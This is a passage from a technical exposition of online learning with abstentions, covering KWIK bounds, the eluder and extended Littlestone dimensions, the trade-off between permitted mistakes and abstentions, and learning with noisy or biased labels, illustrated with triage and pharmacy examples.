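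For n switches, the method for linear functions works too, except that a switch that is up in two of the combined settings cancels out. At most n settings can be independent, so the learner abstains at most n times. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves the bound this way. There are 2^n possible wirings, and no class of that size has a KWIK bound below log₂(2^n) = n. With 20 switches, 20 abstentions are enough for 1,048,576 possible wirings, and the learner only has to solve linear equations, without listing the wirings.

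For parities, banning mistakes doesn't raise the bound. If the learner always had to predict, an adversary could turn on one switch at a time and make all n predictions wrong.

The bar problem from the previous section, with an instigator and a peacemaker among n patrons, lies between the two extremes. Enumeration's general bound is n(n − 1) − 1 abstentions, while ELdim(H, 0) is n(n + 1)/2 − 2. For 20 patrons, these are 379 and 208.

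The adversary reaches this number by numbering the patrons and reporting "no fight" every night:

1. On the first night only patron 1 comes, on the second patrons 1 and 2, and so on up to n − 1 patrons. These n − 1 abstentions rule out every pair in which the instigator has a lower number than the peacemaker.
2. The adversary then uses groups of patrons with consecutive numbers to rule out the other n(n − 1)/2 pairs one at a time, until only one is left.

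Linear algebra shows that the adversary cannot force more abstentions. Each abstention gives a list with a 1 for every pair that contradicts the label and a 0 for every other pair. These lists and the all-ones list are linearly independent and lie in a space of dimension n(n + 1)/2 − 1, so there can be at most n(n + 1)/2 − 2 abstentions.

Singletons, which label exactly one input positive, are at the upper end. The pharmacy with one contaminated batch among 1,000 is an example. One mistake was enough there, but a learner that isn't allowed any has to abstain on every new batch until it has seen the contaminated one, so it may have to send 999 batches to the laboratory. Sayedi and colleagues point out that on inputs of n bits, learning a singleton can take 2^n − 1 abstentions if no mistakes are allowed, compared with one mistake if they are.

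Sayedi and colleagues also show that the bound |H| − 1 is exact whenever every group of two or more hypotheses in H has an input that separates one hypothesis from all the others in the group. The adversary can then always choose the label that removes only that hypothesis. Threshold rules satisfy this condition, which is why the triage learner may need all seven referrals.

Conjunctions are a more practical example. Suppose an insurer pays a claim only if certain boxes on a form are ticked and certain others are not, and the learner doesn't know which boxes matter. Li, Littman and Walsh note that with n boxes, a learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. It starts with 2n possible requirements, since each box might have to be ticked or unticked. Its first mistake is on a claim that the insurer paid, which rules out half of them, and every later mistake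 rules out at least one more.

They say that the number of abstentions may grow at least as fast as 2^(n/2) for a learner that must never be wrong. The true number is larger. A rule that specifies all n boxes accepts only one way of filling in the form, so the conjunctions include every singleton on n bits, and the learner may need at least 2^n − 1 abstentions. With 20 boxes, a learner that is allowed to err can make at most 21 mistakes, while one that must never err may need at least 1,048,575 abstentions.

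| Class | Number of rules | Mistakes if the learner must always predict | Abstentions if it must never be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities on n bits | 2^n | n | n |
| Thresholds with c possible cutoffs | c | log₂ c, rounded down | c − 1 |
| Singletons on n bits | 2^n | 1 | 2^n − 1 |
| Conjunctions on n bits | 3^n + 1 | at most n + 1 | at least 2^n − 1 |
| Singletons on an infinite set | infinite | 1 | no bound |
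| Thresholds on [0, 1] | infinite | no bound | no bound |

Parities and conjunctions differ in how much the less helpful label reveals. Each time the learner abstains, it can rule out half of the remaining wirings, whether the lamp is on or off. But when the insurer rejects a claim, the learner can rule out only the rules that would have accepted it, which may be a tiny fraction of those left.

The classes in the last two rows of the table have no finite KWIK bound, but for different reasons. Thresholds on [0, 1] don't even have a finite mistake bound. Singletons on an infinite set can be learned with one mistake, but a learner that isn't allowed any mistakes has to abstain on every new input.

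A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so every class it uses is finite, but learning a finite class without mistakes can still take many abstentions. If cutoffs between 0 and 1 have six decimal places, there are about a million of them, and the learner may need about a million abstentions. The KWIK ideal is a bound on abstentions that is polynomial in the number of bits. Parities meet it, but singletons and conjunctions don't.

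### Why linear functions escape

The proof that H must be finite depends on having only two labels. An abstention splits the surviving hypotheses into two groups, and if infinitely many hypotheses survive, at least one group must be infinite. When the output can be any number, an abstention can split the hypotheses into infinitely many small groups.

Hanneke's simplest example is the class of constant functions, where each function outputs one fixed whole number for every input. The class is infinite, but the learner abstains only once, because the first output it sees identifies the function. A linear function with two unknown weights takes two useful observations. The possible pairs of weights form a plane, which the first observation narrows to a line and the second to a single point.

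With k possible labels, Hanneke's lower bound on the number of abstentions is log_k |H|. A class of a million rules therefore needs at least 20 abstentions with two labels and at least 6 with ten. An infinite class can be learned with no mistakes and a bounded number of abstentions only if at least one input can receive infinitely many labels.

The learner must also observe the number itself. Suppose a hospital calculates a patient's risk as a weighted sum of d measurements. If the learner sees the exact risk after abstaining, it needs at most d abstentions. If it sees only whether the risk was above zero, there is no finite bound when d is at least 2, because each label is a single bit and the class of rules is infinite.

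Rounding has a milder effect, but only if the weights have a known maximum size. Suppose a function multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by an unknown weight between −1,000 and 1,000, and the learner has to predict the output to within 0.01. If observations are exact, the learner can work out the weight from a single observation with a nonzero input.

Now suppose the learner sees outputs only to within 0.01. If the first input is 0.00002, the output could be anything from −0.02 to 0.02, so the learner abstains. Seeing the output may still leave a range of 1,000 for the weight, so if the next input is twice as large, the learner must abstain again. The adversary can keep doubling the input and force 16 abstentions before the input passes 1. If the weight had no maximum size, the adversary could start with an even smaller input and force any number of abstentions.

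This is an example of a general result that Li, Foster and colleagues give for linear functions. If the weight vector has norm at most R and each input has norm at most 1, the eluder dimension at accuracy ε grows in proportion to d log(R/ε).

For functions with values between 0 and 1, Hanneke replaced the number of hypotheses with the *covering number*, the smallest number of functions such that every hypothesis in the class is within a given distance of one of them at every input. He proved that, in essence, the eluder dimension at a given accuracy is finite when the corresponding covering number is finite. An infinite class can therefore have a finite eluder dimension if finitely many functions approximate it closely enough. But he notes that many common classes have infinite covering numbers.

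### The eluder dimension and its two patterns

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to analyse algorithms that find the most rewarding action by trying different ones. It measures how long an adversary can keep choosing inputs whose outputs the learner can't yet estimate from earlier observations, so a small eluder dimension limits how many such inputs the learner can face.

Their original definition differs slightly from the one here. It requires two hypotheses that nearly agree on the earlier inputs but differ on the new one, and neither has to fit the outputs the learner observed. Li, Foster and colleagues use a newer version, in which the disagreement must be with the target function. For binary labels, this newer version equals ELdim(H, 0), because a KWIK learner has already discarded any hypothesis that contradicts a label.

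Before the work of Li, Foster and colleagues, the classes known to have small eluder dimension were mainly functions on small sets of inputs, linear functions and generalized linear functions, which pass a weighted sum through an increasing function. They used parities to show that there are others. Any generalized linear representation of the parities on n bits needs at least 2^(n/2) − 1 dimensions. For 20 bits, that is at least 1,023 dimensions, while the eluder dimension is 20.

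They also proved that every long sequence of forced abstentions contains one of two simpler patterns. In both, each input on a list comes with a hypothesis that disagrees with the target there:

- In a *star*, each hypothesis differs from the target on its own input and agrees with it on all the others in the list. The length of the longest star is the *star number*. Singletons have a large one, because each batch in the pharmacy could be the only contaminated one.
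- In a *threshold pattern*, each hypothesis agrees with the target on all earlier inputs and differs from it on its own input and all later ones. The length of the longest such pattern is the *threshold dimension*. Triage rules have a star number of only 2, but the adversary can move through the scores in order and force seven abstentions.

If M is the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension, the eluder dimension lies between M and 4^M. The lower bound holds because stars and threshold patterns are both sequences of forced abstentions. To prove the upper bound, we draw a dot for each input in a sequence of forced abstentions and join every pair of dots with a line. We colour the line red if the earlier input's hypothesis agrees with the target on the later input, and blue if it doesn't. A group of dots joined only by red lines is a star, and a group joined only by blue lines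 is a threshold pattern. By Ramsey's theorem, for any chosen size, a large enough drawing contains a group of that size joined by lines of one colour.

A better proof could not remove the exponential gap in the upper bound, because Li, Foster and colleagues showed that some classes with eluder dimension N have a star number and a threshold dimension below a constant times log₂ N. An adversary can therefore force many abstentions even when both are small.

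The eluder dimension is finite if and only if both the star number and the threshold dimension are finite. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this equivalence for classes of policies. For binary labels, the equivalence and Hanneke's result together imply that all three are finite exactly when the class is finite.

Hanneke also proved that the star number multiplied by the Littlestone dimension is at least log₂|H|. An infinite class with a finite mistake bound must therefore have an infinite star number. The adversary can then find lists of any length on which each input might be the only exception, so a learner that must never be wrong has to check them one by one.

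## How many abstentions does one permitted mistake save?

In the pharmacy with one contaminated batch among 1,000, one permitted mistake saves all 999 abstentions. In other problems it saves fewer, and in some it replaces only one abstention. Sayedi and colleagues gave an algorithm that uses k permitted mistakes to reduce the number of abstentions for any finite class.

### Guessing where a mistake would leave few hypotheses

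A mistake also gives the learner information, because it rules out every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer. Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm guesses only where a mistake would rule out nearly all of them. With one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many hypotheses in the version space give each label to the new input, and compares the smaller group, the minority, with √|H|:

1. If the minority has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, the learner gives the majority's label.
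2. Otherwise it abstains.
3. Once it has made its mistake, it switches to the enumeration algorithm and never guesses again.

Each abstention in step 2 removes at least √|H| hypotheses, whichever label is right, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its mistake. The mistake leaves only the minority, so the learner abstains fewer than √|H| more times during enumeration, for a total of at most 2√|H|. For a class of 2^20 (1,048,576) rules, that limit is 2,048 abstentions, while enumeration alone may take 1,048,575.

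With k permitted mistakes, the learner compares the minority with s = |H|^(k/(k+1)), and recalculates s after each mistake. The proof is by induction on k:

1. Before the first mistake, each abstention removes at least s hypotheses, so there are at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.
2. The first mistake leaves at most s hypotheses and k − 1 permitted mistakes. By the result for k − 1, the learner then abstains at most k·s^(1/k) = k|H|^(1/(k+1)) times.
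3. Together these make at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

The learner can do slightly better by lowering its threshold after each abstention. Suppose it may make one mistake and wants at most m rounds without a correct answer. If the minority has at most m hypotheses, the learner guesses the majority's answer, because after a mistake enumeration would need at most m − 1 abstentions. Otherwise it abstains, which removes at least m + 1 hypotheses, and lowers m by one. The numbers removed add up to about m²/2 for the starting value of m, so a starting value of about √(2|H|) is enough. For 2^20 rules, that is m = 1,447.

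Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is closely related to a well-known puzzle. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, they would have to try every floor from the bottom up. With two eggs and 100 floors, they can start at floor 14. If the egg breaks, they test floors 1 to 13 in order with the other egg, for at most 14 drops. As long as it survives, they go up 13 floors, then 12, and so on, so the total never exceeds 14.

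A broken egg is like a mistake, because both are limited in number but leave few possibilities. The last egg must survive until the final drop but may break on it, so k mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (2026) gives the number of floors that T drops and K eggs can test as C(T, 1) + … + C(T, K), where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of T. With two eggs, 14 drops can test 14 + 91 = 105 floors, and 13 drops can test only 91.

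### Trees with solid and dashed edges

The bound (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) depends only on the size of the class, so it also gives 2,048 for the lamp with 20 switches, even though 20 abstentions and no mistakes are enough. Zhang and Chaudhuri found the exact number of abstentions needed for each class by extending Littlestone's mistake trees.

An extended mistake tree follows the same rules, except that its branches may differ in length and it has two kinds of edges. Each internal node has a solid edge to each child and a dashed edge to just one of them. If the learner predicts, the adversary declares the prediction wrong and follows the solid edge with the other label. If the learner abstains, the adversary follows the dashed edge. Every round therefore ends in a mistake or an abstention.

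A tree is *(k, m)-difficult* if every path from the root to a leaf that uses at most k solid edges has length at least m. The extended Littlestone dimension ELdim(H, k) is the largest m for which H has such a tree. For k = 0 it is the number of forced abstentions from the previous section. For k of at least 1 and a finite class with more than one hypothesis,

ELdim(H, k) = 1 + maxₓ max_y min(ELdim(H(x, y), k), ELdim(H(x, y′), k − 1)).

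Here x ranges over the disagreement region, y is one label, y′ is the other, and H(x, y) is the set of hypotheses that give x the label y. The adversary picks the input x and the label y that it will give after an abstention. The learner then either abstains and keeps all k permitted mistakes, or predicts y and faces the hypotheses in H(x, y′) with k − 1 permitted mistakes left, whichever is better for it.

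Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm, SOA.DK, extends Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm with "don't know" answers. It handles each input as follows:

1. If the input lies outside the disagreement region, the learner gives the label on which all the surviving hypotheses agree.
2. If the input lies inside it and the learner has no mistakes left, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it works out the worst future after each of the three answers. For a prediction, this is the ELdim of the hypotheses that would survive if the prediction were wrong, with one mistake fewer. For ⊥, it is the larger ELdim of the two groups, with k unchanged. The learner gives the answer with the smallest number.

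The table shows these numbers for the first patient in the triage problem, with eight possible cutoffs and one permitted mistake.

| Score | After a wrong "urgent" | After a wrong "not urgent" | After ⊥ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | not urgent |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | not urgent |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | not urgent or ⊥ |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | ⊥ |

Scores 5, 6 and 7 mirror scores 3, 2 and 1, with the two labels exchanged. The worst first patient takes one round and leaves two more, so ELdim(H, 1) is 3, compared with 7 when no mistakes are permitted.

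No deterministic learner can guarantee a smaller total than SOA.DK, but a learner that randomizes may do better on average. For learning without abstentions, *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate dimension that equals the smallest expected number of mistakes a learner can guarantee. For example, if two rules disagree on one input, a learner that tosses a coin expects half a mistake, while an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make a full mistake.

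### Thresholds are the hardest class of their size

Zhang and Chaudhuri also give an upper bound on ELdim that is easier to calculate. A plan that fixes which input comes next after every possible sequence of labels forms a binary tree with t levels of inputs and 2^t paths. A path counts only if some hypothesis in H gives all the labels along it. The *tree shattering coefficient* S(H, t) is the largest number of paths that count in any such tree.

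If an adversary can force t rounds without a correct answer from a learner with k permitted mistakes, then

S(H, t) ≥ C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1).

The proof follows the recursion. The first input splits H into two groups. The adversary can still force t − 1 rounds from one group against a learner permitted k mistakes, and t − 1 rounds from the other against a learner permitted k − 1. The total number of paths is the sum of the numbers for the two groups, and the sums of binomial coefficients add in the same way by Pascal's rule. ELdim(H, k) is therefore at most the largest t that satisfies the inequality.

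S(H, t) never exceeds |H|, so we can replace it with |H| when the class is finite. Threshold rules reach the resulting bound exactly, so no class of the same size is harder. The numbers for 2^20 thresholds are as follows:

| Permitted mistakes | Limit on abstentions from (k + 1)\|H\|^(1/(k+1)), rounded down | Exact worst total of mistakes and abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
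| 1 | 2,048 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 304 | 184 |
| 3 | 128 | 71 |
| 4 | 80 | 42 |
| 10 | 38 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |

The first permitted mistake saves 1,047,128 rounds, the second 1,263, the third 113 and the fourth 29. Once the number of permitted mistakes, k, reaches 10, allowing more saves nothing, because the total of mistakes and abstentions has reached the Littlestone dimension, 20, and cannot fall below it. Littlestone's algorithm may make 20 mistakes on this class. SOA.DK with k = 10 makes at most 10, and its mistakes and abstentions together come to at most 20. It therefore avoids ten mistakes for ten abstentions, and no learner could do better. As Sayedi and colleagues note, a learner can always guess where it would have abstained, so it needs at least one abstention for each mistake it removes from the best possible bound.

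For parities, each permitted mistake saves one abstention. With n switches, the KWIK bound and the Littlestone dimension are both n, so mistakes and abstentions total n however many mistakes the learner is allowed.

Unions of singletons behave in the opposite way. Suppose the pharmacy receives an endless supply of batches, of which at most l are contaminated. A learner with l permitted mistakes can call every new batch safe and never abstain. With fewer than l, it has no limit on its abstentions. The adversary reports a batch as contaminated whenever the learner calls it safe, and as safe whenever the learner abstains. Once the learner has used up its mistakes, there may still be a contaminated batch to come, so it has to abstain on every new one. If l = 3, the learner's abstentions are still unlimited with one or two permitted mistakes, but it never needs to abstain with three.

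### If the permitted mistake can be ruinous

None of these numbers depends on how bad a mistake is, so permitting one mistake still leaves the total loss unlimited if the loss from a mistake has no maximum.

Suppose a mistake is as bad as M referrals. For the 2^20 thresholds, permitting no mistakes limits the loss to 1,048,575 referrals, and permitting one limits it to M + 1,446. Permitting one mistake gives the better guarantee only if M is less than about 1.05 million. If a hospital cannot name a maximum for M, only k = 0 gives it a finite limit on its loss.

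The learner also risks its mistake without waiting for an emergency. In the triage table, it sends the first patient with a score of 1 to the waiting room, although under one of the eight rules this patient needs a doctor at once. It takes this risk because a mistake would reveal which rule is true. The pharmacy is a starker case because the learner's only possible mistake there is to pass the contaminated batch. It saves 999 laboratory tests by letting that batch reach patients.

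If a hospital's triage permits only the harmless kind of mistake, a false alarm, and never a missed emergency, each permitted mistake saves only one abstention. The adversary can again send the seven non-urgent patients in order of their scores. Each time, one surviving rule classifies the patient as urgent, so the learner must not answer "not urgent". It can only abstain or raise a false alarm, so abstentions and false alarms still total seven. The large savings for thresholds depend on permitting either kind of mistake, including a missed emergency.

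### Faster algorithms for disjunctions

SOA.DK and the minority rule must both examine the whole hypothesis class, which is impractical when n yes-or-no variables give 2^n rules. Sayedi and colleagues found fast algorithms for two important classes.

One is the class of *monotone disjunctions*, rules that say "yes" if at least one of certain variables is present. For example, someone with an allergy reacts to a meal if it contains at least one harmful ingredient, and the learner has to find out which of n ingredients are harmful. It sorts the ingredients into three pools, "harmful", "harmless" and "unknown", and starts with all of them in "unknown". For each meal it does the following:

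1. If the meal contains an ingredient from the harmful pool, it answers "reaction".
2. If all the ingredients are in the harmless pool, it answers "no reaction".
3. If neither applies and the meal contains two or more unknown ingredients, it answers "reaction". If this is wrong, it moves them all to the harmless pool.
4. If the meal contains exactly one unknown ingredient, it abstains, and the outcome shows where that ingredient belongs.

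Each mistake removes at least two ingredients from the unknown pool, and each abstention removes one. With n ingredients, a learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most n − 2M times, and M is at most n/2. With 30 ingredients, it makes at most 15 mistakes, and if it makes 10, it abstains at most 10 times. Even the best learner that can't abstain may make 30 mistakes.

A refinement reduces the limit to n/3 mistakes. The learner now also abstains on meals with two unknown ingredients, if nothing else in the meal is in doubt. If such a meal causes a reaction, the learner records the two as a pair, at least one of which is harmful. It guesses "reaction" if a meal contains three unknown ingredients, or one member of a pair together with another ingredient whose status is not yet settled. If a guess involving a pair is wrong, the pair's other member must be harmful, so every mistake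 settles at least three ingredients. The learner abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times.

Both algorithms make only false alarms, because they answer "no reaction" only when they know that every ingredient is harmless. If false alarms do little harm and missed reactions are ruinous, false alarms are the kind of mistake to permit. But the algorithms need to see the true label after every answer, and a person who trusts a false alarm won't eat the meal, so nobody finds out that it was false and the learner cannot find out that the ingredients are harmless.

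*Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) reduces the number of mistakes further, to at most εn for any fixed fraction ε, while the number of abstentions grows only in proportion to n. Flemotomos (2018) explains the proof in detail and shows how the algorithm extends the idea of pairs to larger groups. The learner stores groups of ingredients, each containing at least one that is harmful. If a meal includes a set of ingredients that very many of these groups share, the learner guesses "reaction". If the guess is wrong, the shared ingredients are harmless, and the learner can delete them from all those groups at once. This leaves many smaller groups that each still contain a harmful ingredient.

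The drawback is an enormous constant in the bound on abstentions. In Flemotomos's version, the bound for n/3 mistakes is roughly 3^256 abstentions per ingredient, while Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most one and a half per ingredient. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam's other algorithm has more practical bounds, on the order of n log log n / log n mistakes and n² log log n abstentions.

They also proved that this is close to the best possible. If a learner's number of mistakes grows more slowly than n / log n, its number of abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. Allowing one mistake, or any other fixed number, therefore still leaves an impractical number of abstentions for large disjunctions.

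### Linear separators with a margin

The other class consists of rules that say "yes" if a weighted sum w · x is positive. Because there are infinitely many weight vectors w, Sayedi and colleagues measure the volume of the surviving ones instead of counting them. They assume that each input and the true weight vector have length 1, and that the true weighted sum is always at least γ, the *margin*, away from zero. Small changes to the true weights therefore don't change any label, so the surviving volume never reaches zero. In d dimensions, the starting volume is at most R = (1 + √d/γ)^d times the final volume.

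With k permitted mistakes, the learner sets C = R^(1/k). If the weight vectors that give one label make up at most 1/C of the volume, it answers with the other label. Otherwise it abstains. Each mistake divides the volume by at least C, which can happen only k times. Each abstention removes at least 1/C of the volume, so the learner abstains at most about C ln R times.

In two dimensions with γ = 0.1, R is about 229, and the limit is about 1,250 abstentions with one permitted mistake and 82 with two. In ten dimensions, R is over 10^15, and the limit is about 5 × 10^16 abstentions with one permitted mistake and about 1,140 with ten.

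These figures assume that the learner knows the volumes exactly, but computing them is too hard in practice. The learner instead estimates them by drawing random weight vectors from the surviving set, which increases the number of abstentions by a constant factor. The limit of k mistakes then holds only with high probability, which matters if an extra mistake could be ruinous.

### Answers that name several labels

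A learner that abstains reports nothing, even if it has partial knowledge. For example, a doctor who cannot tell which of two infections a patient has may still be able to rule out a third. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies learners that may name several labels at once. Each hypothesis also assigns a set of possible labels to each input. In one example, the learner predicts the motion of a car. The laws of physics limit where the car can be a moment later but don't determine what the driver will do.

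An answer is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. An answer that omits the actual label is an *overconfidence mistake*, and one that includes an excluded label is an *underconfidence mistake*. Naming every label is the nearest equivalent of ⊥, but here it is a mistake whenever the true hypothesis excludes at least one label.

Suppose one machine in a factory never fails and every other machine sometimes does. Each day the learner sees one machine and names the possible outcomes. For the perfect machine, the right answer is "works". For any other machine, both "works" and "works or fails" are acceptable, as long as the answer includes what happens that day. When a machine works, the learner doesn't find out whether it could have failed, so it may make the underconfidence mistake of answering "works or fails" for the perfect machine without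 knowing it.

Kosoy's *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. It is again defined using a tree of inputs, but a node can now have more than two branches, each with a different label, and one branch is marked. If the learner's prediction leaves out one of the node's labels, the adversary picks that label and causes an overconfidence mistake. If the prediction includes them all, the adversary follows the marked branch, and the round counts as a mistake if the hypothesis at the end of the path excludes one of the node's labels. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that such a tree can guarantee on every path.

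With n machines the dimension is n − 1, so with 1,000 machines an adversary can eventually force 999 mistakes. If the learner saw the full set of possible outcomes after each answer, it would need to make only one mistake. It would say "works or fails" about every new machine until it reached the perfect one.

Kosoy proved that, for a finite set of labels, the best possible bound on mistakes over N rounds can grow in only three ways. If the ambiguous dimension is finite, the bound equals that dimension, however long the run. If it is infinite but the ordinary Littlestone dimension is finite, the bound grows roughly as √N. If both are infinite, the adversary can cause a mistake in every round.

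A factory with infinitely many machines has the middle rate. The learner can say "works or fails" the first √N times it sees a machine and then, if the machine has never failed, switch to "works". It makes at most √N underconfidence mistakes, all on the perfect machine. It can make an overconfidence mistake only on a machine it has already seen √N times, so it makes at most √N of those too. Over a million rounds, the total is at most 2,000 mistakes.

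The same three rates occur in apple tasting, where the learner gets feedback after only one of its two predictions. Kosoy showed that every apple-tasting problem has an ambiguous counterpart with the same best mistake bound. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives an even smaller example of how much feedback matters, with one input, three labels and three hypotheses that each accept two of the labels. The learner's regret never exceeds log₂ 3, or about 1.6, if it sees every correct answer after each round, but is at least a ninth of the number of rounds if it doesn't find out whether its own answer was a mistake.

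Kosoy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but in a hospital or a factory, overconfidence is usually the ruinous kind. A learner can avoid it completely by outputting every label that some surviving hypothesis allows. But in the factory, it would output "works or fails" for the perfect machine every time, and if it saw no other machine, it would make an underconfidence mistake in every round.

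## What happens when labels are noisy or no hypothesis is exactly right?

A learner can avoid mistakes by abstaining until all hypotheses consistent with the labels so far agree, provided that those labels are correct and one of the hypotheses is exactly right. When labels are noisy, the same input can give different outputs, even if the class contains a hypothesis that correctly describes the average. The learner can average out this noise by abstaining more often to collect more observations. If no hypothesis in the class fits every input, however, extra observations can't fix that.

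### Learning a probability

The simplest noisy problem that Li and colleagues consider is a biased coin. The learner has to predict p, the probability of heads, to within ε. If it could observe p directly, it would need to abstain only once, but each abstention shows it just one toss.

The learner abstains T times and from then on predicts the fraction of heads it saw. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, this fraction misses p by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Tε²). Setting that probability equal to δ gives

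T = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, T is 185 abstentions. Halving ε raises the number to 738.

The same method works for triage when patients with the same score may have different true labels. The learner treats each of the seven scores as a separate coin. To keep the total probability of failure at 0.05, it allows each coin a failure probability of 0.05/7. This requires 282 abstentions per score, or 1,974 in all, compared with seven for memorization without noise.

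The learner also no longer guarantees a correct label, even with these abstentions. It guarantees only that its estimates are accurate within ε with probability 1 − δ. Suppose it predicts that 3% of patients with a score of 2 are urgent. Even if that is exactly right, somebody still has to decide where these patients go. Sending them all to the waiting room would be a mistake for about three in every hundred, and the only way to avoid those mistakes is to refer every patient with that score forever.

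Reducing the failure probability δ takes few extra abstentions, because T grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Suppose the loss from a failed run is at most M times the loss from one referral. Setting δ = 1/M then keeps the expected loss from failure to at most that of one referral. For the coin with ε = 0.1 and M equal to a billion, this takes only 1,071 abstentions. The number of abstentions therefore stays manageable even when the known maximum loss is enormous, but if the loss has no maximum, no choice of δ is small enough to guarantee a limit on the expected loss.

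### Linear functions with noisy outputs

The coin learner can keep observing the same input. With linear functions, an adversary may never repeat an input, so the learner has to combine observations of different inputs.

In the navigation problem, the learner found the cost of the edge [0, 1, 1] by subtracting the cost of [1, 0, 0] from that of [1, 1, 1]. Suppose each observed cost now includes independent noise with standard deviation σ. On the first trip, the learner observes the cost of [1, 1, 1] four times and that of [1, 0, 0] once, so the noise in the difference between their averages has standard deviation σ√(1/4 + 1), or about 1.12σ. After 100 trips it is about 0.11σ, and the learner can answer if that is small enough.

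Some combinations magnify noise instead. Suppose the learner has observed the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) once each and now receives (0, 1). The new input equals 100 times the second input minus 100 times the first, so without noise the learner could answer exactly. With noise, the standard deviation of its answer would be about 141σ, so it should abstain.

Li and colleagues describe an algorithm by Strehl and Littman that accounts for both effects. It estimates the weights by least squares, choosing those that minimize the sum of the squared errors on past observations. Before using the estimate, it checks how many earlier inputs it has and how close they are to the new one. It also checks whether the earlier inputs are suitable for a least-squares estimate. Two nearly parallel inputs would fail this second check. The algorithm abstains if either check fails.

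This algorithm has a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, compared with d when there is no noise. With ten variables and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is ten million. If an adversary presents only inputs with a single nonzero entry, the problem splits into d separate estimates like the coin's, which together need on the order of d/ε² observations, or about 1,000 here. Noise alone doesn't explain a figure as large as ten million, so better algorithms may be possible.

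Li and colleagues had no bound for the planar-distance problem with noise, although three abstentions are enough without noise. They left open whether any general method can turn a KWIK algorithm for exact observations into one that tolerates noise.

### A rule with a few exceptions

When no hypothesis in the class H is exactly right, Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the true labels differ from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs, which they call the *l-bias assumption*. The learner knows l, but not which hypothesis is nearly right or where the exceptions are.

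Suppose a hospital has a single triage rule, "urgent if the score is at least 5", and knows that it is right for all but at most two patients. Each input includes the patient's full record, so no two inputs are the same. H contains only this rule, so the learner doesn't have to work out which rule is right, but the exceptions cause the same problem as the contaminated batches in the pharmacy's endless supply. If the number of permitted mistakes, k, is less than l, there may still be an exception to come when the learner has used up its mistakes. It then has to abstain on every new patient, because even after a million labels that agree with the rule, it can't rule out that the next patient is an exception.

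If the learner may make l mistakes, it can follow the rule every time and never abstain. A larger class doesn't help when k is less than l, because the adversary can pick any one hypothesis in the class and use the same strategy.

An infinite class can be worse. Zhang and Chaudhuri's example is the pharmacy, assuming that at most d batches are contaminated, which gives the class Littlestone dimension d. If up to l more batches can be contaminated than assumed, for a total of l + d, any learner allowed fewer than l + d mistakes may have to abstain forever.

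Once enough mistakes are allowed, the number of abstentions is finite. The learner runs SOA.DK, the optimal algorithm from the previous section, on an enlarged class that contains every hypothesis in H with every possible choice of up to l exceptions. For a finite H and k of at least l, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that mistakes and abstentions together number at most

e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e is about 2.718. Their proof also contains a tighter inequality. An adversary can force t rounds without a correct answer only if

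C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H| · (C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l)).

Without exceptions, the right-hand side would be |H|. The extra factor counts the ways to place up to l exceptions among t rounds. For a class of 1,000 rules, the limits are as follows:

| Permitted mistakes | Two exceptions, simple formula | Two exceptions, tighter inequality | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 999 |
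| 1 | no limit | no limit | 44 |
| 2 | 8,155 | 3,000 | 18 |
| 3 | 344 | 110 | 12 |
| 4 | 136 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 92 | 26 | 10 |

The learner must reserve two of its permitted mistakes for the exceptions, and only the remaining k − l reduce the number of abstentions. If a mistake can do unlimited harm, no row with two exceptions is acceptable. The hospital must either refer patients without limit or permit at least two mistakes.

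For an infinite class of Littlestone dimension d, Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound is (k + 1)e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − d)), provided that k is at least l + d. With d = 3 and l = 2, the bound is about 977,000 rounds for five permitted mistakes and about 430 for ten. Some classes need far fewer. In the pharmacy example, a learner permitted five mistakes never has to abstain.

The l-bias assumption can also describe a small number of incorrect labels. If every input includes its round number, no input repeats, and an exception can be a single wrong label. Zhang and Chaudhuri use this to cover experts who make at most l mistakes. Random noise, however, usually keeps producing wrong labels throughout a run, so no fixed l covers it.

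Randomizing doesn't remove the limit. Suppose the hospital's learner chooses a probability for each of its three answers, and its expected number of mistakes must not exceed one, while there may be two exceptions. The adversary sees the probabilities but not the answer drawn. It makes a patient an exception whenever the learner follows the rule with probability above one half, and otherwise gives the label that the rule predicts. The learner can follow the rule with probability above one half only once, because if it did so twice, its expected number of mistakes would exceed one. For every other patient, it must put at least half of its probability on abstaining or contradicting the rule. Contradicting the rule is always a mistake for these patients, so the learner can give that answer a probability above one quarter only a few times. For all the remaining patients, it abstains with probability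 at least one quarter. Over a million patients, the expected number of referrals is therefore at least about 250,000.

### A class that is slightly wrong everywhere

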